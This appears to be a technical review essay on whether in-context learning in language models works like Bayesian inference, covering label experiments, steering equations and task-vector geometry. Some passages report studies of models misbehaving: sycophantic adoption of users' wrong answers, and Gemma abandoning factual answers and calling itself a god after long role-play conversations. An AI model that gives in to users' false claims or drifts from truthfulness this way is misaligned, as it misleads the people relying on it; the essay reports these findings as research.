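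In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) avoided the problem of unknown priors by supplying the prior. They found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, calculated the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With access to code, they could also approximate posteriors that have no simple formula. Current models can therefore apply Bayes' rule as an explicit calculation, but this tells us little about how a model adopts a pirate's voice, which it can do without writing out any calculation.

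### Random and reversed labels

Researchers can also test this by changing only the answers in a few-shot prompt's examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones in classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy barely fell in most cases. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

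If a model simply copied labels from similar examples, random labels should have pushed it towards guessing. They should have had the same effect if it took a gradient step from zero weights, because the step would have added up contributions from random labels. The Bayesian account explains the result more easily because, in Xie and colleagues' theory, every token in an example is evidence about the task. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" can therefore indicate sentiment classification even when many of the labels are wrong.

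Suppose ordinary labelling starts out 10,000 times as probable as reversed labelling, in which "positive" means "negative", and 10% of labels are mistakes under either scheme. A reversed label is then nine times as likely under the reversed scheme as under the ordinary one. Five reversed examples multiply the odds of the reversed scheme by 9⁵, or about 59,000, which makes it the more probable scheme. With random labels, about half of the examples favour each scheme and the evidence cancels out, so the model should keep giving ordinary answers.

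A Bayesian should tolerate a few random labels but begin to lose confidence when there are many, because the labels might also be arbitrary. If that possibility starts at the same odds of 10,000 to 1 against, it becomes more probable than ordinary labelling after about 20 examples, half of them wrong.

| Account | Random labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference about a familiar task | Little harm at first | Ordinary answers, then reversed ones after enough examples |
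| Copying labels from similar examples | Close to guessing | Reversed answers |
| A gradient step from zero weights | Close to guessing | Reversed answers |
| A code that selects a stored routine | Little harm if the text and format select the routine | Reversed answers only if the model can form a code for them |

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models examples with reversed labels. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, while large models could follow the reversed ones. Llama-3.1-8B's slow adoption of scrambled labels in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment also fits a strong prior that enough evidence can overcome. The effect of size is harder to explain. An exact posterior depends on the training text and not on the number of weights, so a Bayesian has to say that small models approximate the posterior badly.

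Labels matter much more when the model can learn their meaning only from the prompt. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained small transformers to sort points into two groups whose positions changed with every prompt. Accuracy was 78.3% with correct labels and 49.6% with shuffled ones. Only the labels could show which group was which, so a Bayesian given shuffled labels would also have had to guess, and the result is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding. Removing information about the order of the examples left accuracy at 78.2%.

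The label experiments are therefore evidence against simple copying as the main explanation of how models perform familiar tasks. They do not distinguish Bayesian inference from a task code, because under either explanation the model can identify the task from the text and format.

### When order is evidence

A defender of the Bayesian account can argue that exchangeability is the wrong standard for language, because order matters in ordinary text, where stories develop and speakers take turns. A model trained on such text may give some probability to a changing source even when the prompt says that the draws are independent. If the source might have changed, recent evidence should count for more, and something like the halfway rule could be sensible. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' theory are not exchangeable either, so the martingale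 results do not directly refute that theory.

One of Chlon and colleagues' experiments supports this defence. They changed the position codes in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example appeared to start at the same place. This reduced the variation between orderings by a factor of about 21 in a prediction task where order was irrelevant, but it raised the average loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats in a task where the first example had a special role. A general-purpose model may make small errors when order is irrelevant because order is so often useful, much as an ideal learner makes errors in cases where its prior is wrong.

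This defence makes the Bayesian account much harder to test. A language model's predictions are always exactly the conditional probabilities of the distribution it assigns to whole texts. If a Bayesian may choose the richer model of text after seeing the results, every order effect and every copying rule is correct inference under some such model.

Defenders of the Bayesian claim can keep it testable by saying in advance which reorderings should leave a sequence's probability unchanged. If each item depends only on the one before, the probability of a sequence depends on its first item and on how many times each step from one item to the next occurs. Aswadi and colleagues use this weaker condition, called *Markov exchangeability*. Under it, the sequences A A B A and A B A A must have the same probability, because both start with A and contain one step each of A to A, A to B and B to A. Most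 other reorderings can change the probability.

Beliefs about a fixed fact offer a stricter test, because they must have the martingale property even when order matters. Suppose four clues have made it 81% probable that a text is a ghost story. A researcher could have the model continue the text many times and ask it for the probability of a ghost story after each continuation. Some answers would be higher and some lower, but if the genre was fixed from the start, they should average 81%, however strongly the words depend on one another.

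Kim and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, since the correct answer to a multiple-choice question stays the same while the model answers it repeatedly. The possibility of a changing source therefore does little to justify the drift they found. But they asked the model for a series of answers and gave a varied series as a formatting example, so it may have been predicting what such a list usually looks like instead of reporting the same belief each time.

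## Do steering and context add up like a prior and evidence?

For a Bayesian choosing between two hypotheses, the log odds are the sum of a term for the prior and a term for each independent piece of evidence. Changing the prompt changes only the evidence, but steering might change the prior, because it pushes a model towards a character without adding any text. If it does, the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt should add on the log-odds scale. Bigelow and colleagues tested this prediction with their character prompts.

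### One equation for two interventions

Their belief dynamics model is a single equation:

log odds of the character = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering vector and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The researchers fit the other four numbers to a model's behaviour:

- b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, which serves as the prior.
- a is the amount that one unit of steering adds.
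- γ sets how much the examples add.
- α is a discount on later examples. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount, and if α is larger, each example adds less than the one before.

The character becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the made-up values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are m − 4 + √N and the crossover is at N = (4 − m)². The switch comes at 16 examples without steering (m = 0), at 9 when m = 1 and at 25 when m = −1.

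| Examples | Probability of the character, m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

One unit of steering adds 1 to the log odds in every row, but it raises the probability by 3 percentage points with no examples and by 23 points with 16. A small change in either steering or context can therefore look like a sudden change of character near the crossover.

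### Where the equation comes from

The term for examples starts with a rule that subtracts a fixed amount from a hypothesis's log likelihood for each answer it predicts incorrectly. Every answer in the prompts fits the character, so only the alternative ("not this character") loses log likelihood, and the gap between the two grows in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues then multiply this gap by N^(−α), because earlier studies found that language models gain less from later examples.

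The steering term assumes that the network represents concepts as directions. A hidden state is then a sum

v = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

where d₁ is the direction for concept 1, β₁ is how much of the concept is present, and the directions are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose a logistic classifier with weights along d₁ can read off the probability of concept 1. The log odds are then β₁‖d₁‖² plus a constant. Adding m·d₁ to the hidden state raises β₁ by m, so it raises the log odds by m‖d₁‖², whatever else the state contains.

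For example, let d₁ be (2, 0). Adding d₁ moves the state (1, 5) to (3, 5) and raises its dot product with d₁ from 2 to 6. Adding d₁ to (−3, 1) gives (−1, 1) and raises the dot product from −6 to −2. Both increases are 4, which is ‖d₁‖². A change of prior would also add the same amount whatever the text, so the researchers describe steering as altering the prior. They built their vectors by subtracting one average hidden state from another, which only approximates d₁, so they fitted a instead of calculating it.

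### How well it predicts behaviour

The main tests used five characters that models rarely adopt by default: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each character and model, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths from −3 to 3 and 25 prompt lengths. They steered at the single layer where steering had the largest effect in a pilot run. To test the equation, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the probabilities at the missing strengths.

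| Test | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with observed crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five characters | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Characters that were already fairly likely | 0.87 | – |
| Scrambled sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

These are very good predictions for an equation with four adjustable numbers, but many of the 725 values are close to 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit. Most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and no prompt lengths or characters were held out. The test therefore shows that steering shifts the curve in a regular way, but not that the equation can predict how a model will respond to an unfamiliar character.

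The equation describes averages over 100 prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that it fits these averages better than the raw data. Suppose half of the prompts have log odds of −3 and half have +3, so the average probability is 50%. Adding 1 to every prompt's log odds raises the average only to 55%, whereas adding 1 to the log odds of a single prompt at 50% would raise its probability to 73%. Individual prompts could therefore follow the equation with one value of a while fitting the averages gave a much smaller one.

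The Bayesian model also includes only two possibilities, that the character is present or that it is absent. Even the test with three sentiment labels compared only the ordinary labelling with the scrambled one. A real prompt might make a pirate, a sailor and an actor all plausible, and steering a language model towards one of them could affect the other two differently.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest several reasons why steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. The model might represent belief nonlinearly, their method might have produced a poor vector, or the model might not represent the characters at all. Any of these could be true, but the theory is hard to refute if successful steering counts as evidence for it and failures are attributed to the model having no belief to change.

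### The same equation without a belief

The equation does not require the model to have beliefs. Let x be a hidden state's position along the character direction. Suppose that examples raise x by some amount g(N), that steering raises it by m, and that later layers convert x into a probability through an S-shaped function. Then

log odds = a × (m + g(N)) + b

If a × g(N) is γN^(1−α), this is Bigelow and colleagues' equation. But x could be a setting instead of a belief, as with persona directions in general. The derivation of the steering term also doesn't use Bayes' rule, since it needs only a direction and a logistic readout.

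*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the S-shape in a model that clearly has no beliefs about a speaker. Each context has a hidden state h, a matrix W converts h into logits, and a "concept" is just a group of tokens. Steering gives

W(h + m·v) = Wh + m·Wv

The second term is the same for every context, so steering always adds the same amount to the difference between two tokens' logits. The paper proves that the probability of the target group rises along an S-shaped curve as m grows.

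This simplified model cannot fully explain the character experiments. The character's answers were evenly split between Yes and No, so a vector that only favoured Yes would have helped on half of the statements and hurt on the rest. Later layers must therefore combine what the vector changes with the meaning of the statement. This is good evidence for an internal variable about the character, but that variable could be a setting or a belief.

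The simplified model's successor does help explain why the equation fails at high strengths. A real transformer rescales its hidden state before converting it into logits. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that as the steering vector comes to dominate, the output depends only on the vector, not on the prompt. A model that gave the same answer to every statement would match the character half the time, which is the chance level that Bigelow and colleagues observed. Their equation instead implies that enough examples can overcome any amount of steering. With the illustrative values, steering at −10 would only move the crossover to 196 examples.

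A Bayesian can reasonably reply that extreme steering creates hidden states that no longer encode a belief, and the theory was already restricted to moderate strengths. But the failure does not support the Bayesian interpretation, since a rescaled readout of a setting would fail in the same way.

Context would act exactly like a steering vector if its effect at some layer lay along one direction and had the same strength at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets out these conditions for prompts that ask for a particular attribute and finds that the strength varies considerably from token to token. So the equation can be accurate for the final answer even though context and steering have different effects inside the network.

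### What happens when steering stops

Bigelow and colleagues kept the steering vector in place while the model read the examples. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an experimenter adds a vector once and the model then reads new evidence.

Li and colleagues used coin tosses because two people can make the same prediction with very different amounts of evidence. If every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen one head in two tosses gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen 20 heads in 40. After another head, the first person's prediction rises to 60% and the second's only to 51%. Li and colleagues call this resistance to change the belief's *weight*, and measure it by the number of new tosses the old belief is worth.

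To make a vector, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for records with 25% heads from the average for records with 75% heads. They added the vector at the last few positions of a record. This changed the model's prediction as a real difference in the record would. Then they showed the model 16 new tosses and measured how much of the change remained.

| Model | Share of a genuine difference that remained | Share of the steered difference that remained |
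|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | at most 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | at most 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (vector added at 16 positions) | 29% | 40% |

In the two smaller models, new evidence removed most of the difference that steering had made. The difference remained after a passage of the same length about a library, so the extra distance did not cause the drop. Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the answer afresh from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. The steering vector changed the current answer but added no evidence to the text for the model to use at later tokens.

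Qwen3.8-27B kept the steered difference about as well as a genuine one, possibly because three quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier positions. However, it was the only model of this type in the steering experiments, and it is newer and larger than the other two.

When Li and colleagues applied the vector at every position, it shifted the log odds by a constant that new evidence did not remove, as the additive equation predicts. A Bayesian might consider this the right comparison, since a prior learned in training also sits in the weights and affects every position. But the constant then depends on the experimenter continuing to apply the vector. At least in the two smaller models, there is little sign that the steering becomes part of the network's own beliefs.

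The experiments also complicate the claim that context acts as evidence. A list of 64 tosses and a sentence giving the number of heads and tails contain the same information about the coin, so each should count as 64 tosses. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights, the list affected the estimate as much as 20 to 53 new tosses would, and the sentence as much as 9 to 151, depending on the model and how the researchers asked for the estimate. Larger models came no closer to 64. For three models that wrote out the counts before answering, both formats had the effect of 58 to 67 tosses. Bigelow and colleagues used one format for all the examples in each test, so γ could partly measure how a model responds to the format.

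### Why later examples count for less

With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the first example adds 1 to the log odds, the second adds 0.41 and the hundredth adds 0.05. Doubling the total evidence takes four times as many examples. In the simplest Bayesian calculation, by contrast, independent examples should each add the same amount on average. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) finds this steady accumulation in a controlled experiment with a known posterior. When a quarter of the examples identified the task, the exact posterior probability of the wrong tasks fell from about 50% after one example to about one in a hundred million after 64.

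Bigelow and colleagues took their discount from observed behaviour. If the nth example contributes A/n^α, the total after N examples is roughly

A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

which is the examples term with γ = A/(1−α). The formula describes diminishing returns accurately, but does not explain them.

The discount could have a Bayesian explanation if the examples are not independent. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) analyses a learner who expects each context to have its own habits. For this learner, repeated observations in one context add less and less evidence, with the total growing roughly as the logarithm of their number, while observations from new contexts keep their full value. Similarly, fifty statements from one questionnaire might provide less evidence about a keen reader than fifty statements from different books and letters. If this explanation is right, more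 varied examples should reduce the discount. Bigelow and colleagues fitted α without varying the sources of the examples, so their results cannot test this.

The size of the response also depends on the model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds of the true answer by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning and by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Two Bayesians could differ this much if they disagreed about how informative the evidence was, so the gap alone doesn't show that either model updates incorrectly.

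The shape of the curve is also a weak test. Under a power law, each further example reduces the model's error by less than the one before, while a Bayesian account predicts an S-shaped rise in probability. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian formula with two power laws and a logistic curve. Its Bayesian formula has no α, and multiplies the number of examples, N, by a constant to allow for weak or strong examples.

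On small networks trained on Xie and colleagues' GINC data, all four formulas fitted about equally well. The Bayesian one best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an average error of 4.9% of the mean probability, against 6.2% for the better power law. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the four formulas had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit as well.

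### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In the additive equation, steering changes the log odds by the same amount in every text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports results that conflict with this for directions related to factuality.

They gave the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in. They trained a classifier at the answer token to find a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They then calculated a *margin* by subtracting the non-factual answer's score along this direction from the factual answer's. A positive margin means the direction still works, and a negative one means it has reversed.

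The researchers' first direction reversed once the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave a couple of false answers. It might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data to find a direction that separated true from false whether or not the model was following such an instruction.

They then replayed two conversations from other sources as though Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For questions on the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. Gemma's answers changed as well:

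| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, the researchers treated denials of experience as factual. A conversation that Gemma generated itself had much the same effect on the margin as the replayed one. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-weight version, and the 4-billion-weight version changed little.

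In another test, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. It barely changed after Gemma appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.

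The researchers also tested steering along a second direction, which they found at the token before the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer Yes. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made Gemma more likely to answer No to questions about chakras, which means that a in the additive equation had changed sign. The effect was more consistent in the consciousness conversation, so a direction can work as intended in one long context and do the opposite in another.

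How a preference-related direction behaves also depends on the character the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction that predicts which tasks a model will choose. In Gemma 3, harmless tasks scored higher along this direction than harmful ones when the model was the default assistant, but lower when it played an evil character. Steering along the direction could make the evil character more evil, but it did not make the assistant measurably more evil.

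These results limit the additive equation's scope but don't refute it. Bigelow and colleagues steered along directions for characters, in prompts that were uniform lists of questions and answers. But their own results contain a hint of the same problem. Steering vectors built from prompts that already contained examples pointed in noticeably different directions from those built without examples, and were less effective at equal length. The direction for a character may therefore change as the context grows, even if a fixed vector works well enough over the range they tested.

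### A role or a belief about the speaker

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play. They suggest that the model reorganises its representations to suit the part it is playing, without changing what it knows or believes about the world. The argument between two copies supports this interpretation, because the margin changed sides too easily to reflect a settled belief about consciousness. The similar results from replayed and self-generated conversations also fit, since both assign the model a part.

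A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this. In the Bayesian account, the main uncertainty is about who is speaking, so a role is a value of the latent variable. If the text alternates between a speaker who claims to be conscious and one who denies it, an ideal predictor should alternate too. It should also learn little about the assistant from a story, because a story's claims are evidence about its characters, not its author. The Bayesian account would therefore predict the weak effect of stories, as long as the model distinguishes an author from a character.

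This reply explains the direction of the changes but not their size. Lampinen and colleagues did not calculate how strongly each message favoured one speaker over another, so there is no posterior to compare with the margin. A setting that follows the most recent role would also alternate during the argument. The two readings would differ if the evidence for a role grew gradually, because a Bayesian's response should depend on how strong the evidence is.

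In a related case, models do respond to the strength of evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four leading models questions they could answer correctly, then added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models accepted the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. Models also followed the user's claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it.

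The results suggest that models treat claims at least partly as evidence, because the audience should have mattered if they had agreed with users merely to please them. They weigh this evidence imperfectly, giving an unsupported claim more weight when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The models also differed greatly, with Claude Sonnet 5 adopting the user's answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. However, Shapira and colleagues studied beliefs about facts, and a model could weigh factual claims sensibly but choose its character in some other way.

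Other experiments have found that a role can change what a model says with little effect on its representation of truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. But a classifier trained to recognise truth still mostly classified the character's mistaken beliefs, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, as false.

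This seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. The two studies read hidden states at different positions, which could explain this, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn. A more plausible explanation is that their prompts described the character without discussing the particular claims, while the conversations in the Gemma study contained long arguments for them. Only questions on the subject of the conversation reversed in Gemma, so taking on a character may not be enough to cause a reversal.

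It is also unclear whether the reversals in Gemma affect its answers. Lampinen and colleagues measured the margin after filling in the answer, so they could not easily test whether that representation had influenced the choice. Their steering experiment doesn't resolve this either, because it used a different direction at an earlier token, where the network performs a different function. Asking a question might itself change the model's role. The main results also come from a small number of conversations with one family of models.

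## Familiar and unfamiliar tasks: when hidden states behave like a posterior

Suppose a network has been trained to multiply by 1 and by 3, and a prompt gives it examples of multiplying by 2.2. If the network infers which known task produced the examples, it should settle on 3, the nearer of the two, however many examples the prompt contains. If it has learned a general way to fit a line, it should approach 2.2. These two behaviors are the *retrieval* and *learning* modes of in-context learning, which correspond roughly to what Mao and colleagues call skill recognition and skill learning.

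In retrieval, the posterior probability of a known slope w is proportional to

exp(−Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. The prediction is the average of the known slopes, weighted by these probabilities. For the learning mode, we can use ridge regression, the Bayesian answer under a normal prior for the slope. If the noise variance is 0.25 and every example happens to have an input of 1 and an answer of 2.2, the two modes give these results:

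| Examples | Probability of "multiply by 3" in retrieval | Slope in retrieval | Slope in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 83% | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 96% | 2.92 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 3.00 | 2.07 |
| 16 | 100% | 3.00 | 2.17 |

The retrieval answer starts out nearly right and gets worse with more evidence, because all the probability has to go to known tasks.

### How many training tasks it takes

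In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison with trained transformers. Each task had eight slopes, one per input number, and each prompt had up to 16 noisy examples. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on those, with new inputs and noise in every prompt. They then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

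With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the retrieval predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the retrieval predictor still did badly.

The effect of further training also changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks moved the network towards retrieval below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, although retrieval would have given a lower training loss there too. The network therefore solved new tasks partly because it did not fully minimise its training loss.

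An imprecise memory of the training tasks might produce a similar result. To check this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each known task in the retrieval predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so it was not just remembering the training tasks imprecisely.

"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means that the network's predictions differ from those of Bayes' rule with the training tasks as the prior. Ridge regression is itself Bayesian under a broader prior that covers every possible task, so the result doesn't rule out that the network's predictions follow a posterior. But it undermines the simplest argument that they should, which assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. A Bayesian account now has to explain what determines the prior, because the training data alone do not.

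The new tasks were also new only in a limited sense, because they came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *Learning Source Structure* tests a transformer on a source outside its training family. In training, each token stood for a pair of symbols that followed independent Markov chains, and the chains were new in every sequence. In the test, the researchers shuffled the token labels, so the two symbols were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior would keep assuming independence, and the theory predicted that this would cause a loss of 2.237 bits per token however long the sequence became. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor lost 2.299 bits per token and the transformer lost 2.309.

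This is strong evidence for a Bayesian description, because the prior predicted the size of the failure in advance. It also shows a limit of the learning mode, since the network could learn any new member of the family from context but not that the family was wrong.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) explains a network's preference for a strategy that fits its training data less well as a trade-off between loss and complexity. It calls the retrieval strategy the *memorizing predictor* and the learning strategy the *generalizing predictor*. Both are Bayesian, but the first has a prior over the training tasks and the second has a prior over the distribution those tasks came from.

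They trained transformers to predict draws from urns, to do linear regression and to classify items. Soon after training began, the networks' predictions in all three settings were close to one of the two predictors or between them. The researchers therefore modelled a network's prediction as

p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalizing prediction)

and calculated p from the log odds of the memorizing predictor:

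log [p / (1 − p)] = γ N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training. ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor fits the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity from the compressed size of its code and data. The memorizing predictor needs a list of every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The researchers fitted α, γ and a third number, β, which sets how strongly the network penalises complexity.

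For example, suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 1. If ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10, the two predictors are equally likely when √N is 100, so the network switches to memorizing after 10,000 steps. If more tasks halve ΔL and double ΔK, √N must reach 400, and the switch comes after 160,000 steps. A moderate increase in the number of tasks can postpone memorizing until after training has ended, which would look like a threshold in the number of tasks.

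With only three fitted numbers, the formula closely predicted the networks' behaviour, explaining an average of 97% of the variation in regression predictions across 72 comparisons with different network widths, prompt lengths and task sizes. It also accounts for *transient generalization*, in which a network solves new tasks early in training and later loses the ability. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted complexity penalty was smaller.

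Wurgaft and colleagues dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' findings. In the urn setting, longer training slowly moved networks towards memorizing, even when there were many tasks. Raventós and colleagues had found that, above the threshold, their regression networks kept approaching ridge regression, including a smaller one trained for two million steps. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold depends partly on training length. They add, however, that networks might never switch to memorizing if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers.

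Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian once we allow for a preference for simple strategies and for slow learning from data. But the probability p in their formula depends on the training, not the prompt. If a prompt clearly fits none of the training tasks, an ideal learner should give the generalizing predictor more weight as examples accumulate. The formula has no term for this, and they fitted it only to prompts from the training tasks. It therefore explains which strategy a network acquires, but not how one network could use both strategies.

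### Hidden states as mixtures of task vectors

If a network calculates a posterior, its hidden states might contain the probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), by Shai and colleagues, looked for such probabilities. A *belief state* is an observer's list of probabilities for the unseen states of a hidden Markov model. According to Yan and colleagues, that study compared a transformer's hidden states with the exact belief states for one such process. Yan and colleagues instead study uncertainty about which of several sources is producing the text, which is closer to the question of how a model changes mode.

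They trained small transformers on three kinds of data: rolls of biased six-sided dice, linear regression problems, and Markov chains with six symbols. In the first experiments, each network had three tasks to learn, such as three different dice. They defined the task vector for task k as

θ(k) = limit, as t grows, of [average h(t) on task k − average h(t) on all tasks]

where h(t) is the hidden state after t tokens. Hendel and Todd had identified task vectors by how they extracted them and what the vectors did when inserted. This definition instead specifies what a task vector is, and it leaves open the possibility that some tasks have none, because the limit may not exist.

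Yan and colleagues proposed that each hidden state is approximately a sum of three parts:

h(t) ≈ μ(t) + [β₁ θ(1) + β₂ θ(2) + β₃ θ(3)] + ν

The first part, μ(t), is the average hidden state at that position, and ν encodes the current token. The middle part is a mixture of the task vectors, whose shares β are never negative and add up to one. We can picture the three task vectors as the corners of a triangle. A network that knows nothing about the task would be near the centre and would move towards a corner as it read more text. The strongest version of the claim is that the shares equal the posterior:

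βₖ ≈ p(task k | text so far)

The researchers could calculate this posterior exactly because they had made the dice and the chains. In a middle layer of the Markov-chain network, the task with the largest share also had the highest posterior probability at essentially every position they checked. The shares explained 98% of the variation in the posterior, compared with 16% for random vectors of the same length. A clustering method that had no task labels found nearly the same corners, so the labels did not create the pattern.

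The pattern holds best in the middle of the network. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, the sum explained only 60% and 52% of the variation in hidden states. A further analysis attributed the drop to the next-token prediction, which takes up more of the hidden state in layers closer to the output.

### Moving a network to a chosen posterior

Even if the shares match the posterior, later layers may not use them. To test whether they do, Yan and colleagues chose random shares and moved the hidden state to the corresponding point in the triangle, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. They then compared the network's output with the prediction a Bayesian would make with those probabilities.

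| Network | Measure of error | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Linear regression | Root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, so the outputs of the first two networks were close to the intended predictions. The regression network improved a lot, but its outputs were still not close to them.

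Two controls on the Markov-chain network support the result. In the first, the researchers moved the hidden state all the way to the most probable task's corner, and the error rose from 0.062 to 0.092. It should have stayed the same if the network acted only on the most probable task. In the second, they kept the same plane but assigned every corner to the wrong task. The error was then 0.198, not much better than the 0.233 they measured without any change. The later layers therefore respond both to the proportions of the mixture and to which task each corner represents.

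The evidence of a belief is much stronger in these small networks than in the steering experiments on language models, because the position follows the exact posterior on ordinary sequences, and moving it changes the predictions roughly as a change in the posterior should.

### A separate place for unfamiliar tasks

Yan and colleagues then trained networks on data that made both modes useful. Three major tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. With more minor tasks, the networks' predictions shifted away from retrieval and towards the learning mode, which uses running statistics such as how often each side of a die has come up.

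Adding minor tasks also left less data for each one, so the researchers separated the two effects in the Markov-chain networks. When they held the data per minor task constant, retrieval persisted with up to 256 minor tasks. Making the network 16 times wider moved the transition from about 32 minor tasks to nearly 400. Both results fit Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off, in which more evidence for each task and a smaller penalty for complexity favour memorizing.

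In networks with many minor tasks, the hidden states for unfamiliar tasks were almost at right angles to the plane containing the three major task vectors. Hidden states confined to a plane can't accurately encode every six-sided die, because a point in a plane has two coordinates and a die has five independent probabilities. Yan and colleagues prove a version of this for networks whose predictions change smoothly with the hidden state. The proof doesn't explain why the new states are nearly at right angles to the plane, but two random directions in a 128-dimensional space usually are. The way these states moved during training is more informative than their final angle. They began inside the plane and moved out as the learning mode developed.

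The researchers tested whether the network uses the two regions for different purposes. In one experiment, they suppressed the part of the hidden state that lies in the major tasks' plane. In the other, they searched outside the plane for the few directions that harmed minor tasks most when suppressed, then measured how suppressing them affected major tasks and new ones. In the table, 100% means the network lost all the benefit it normally gets from context, and more than 100% means it did even worse.

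| Network | Plane suppressed: major tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

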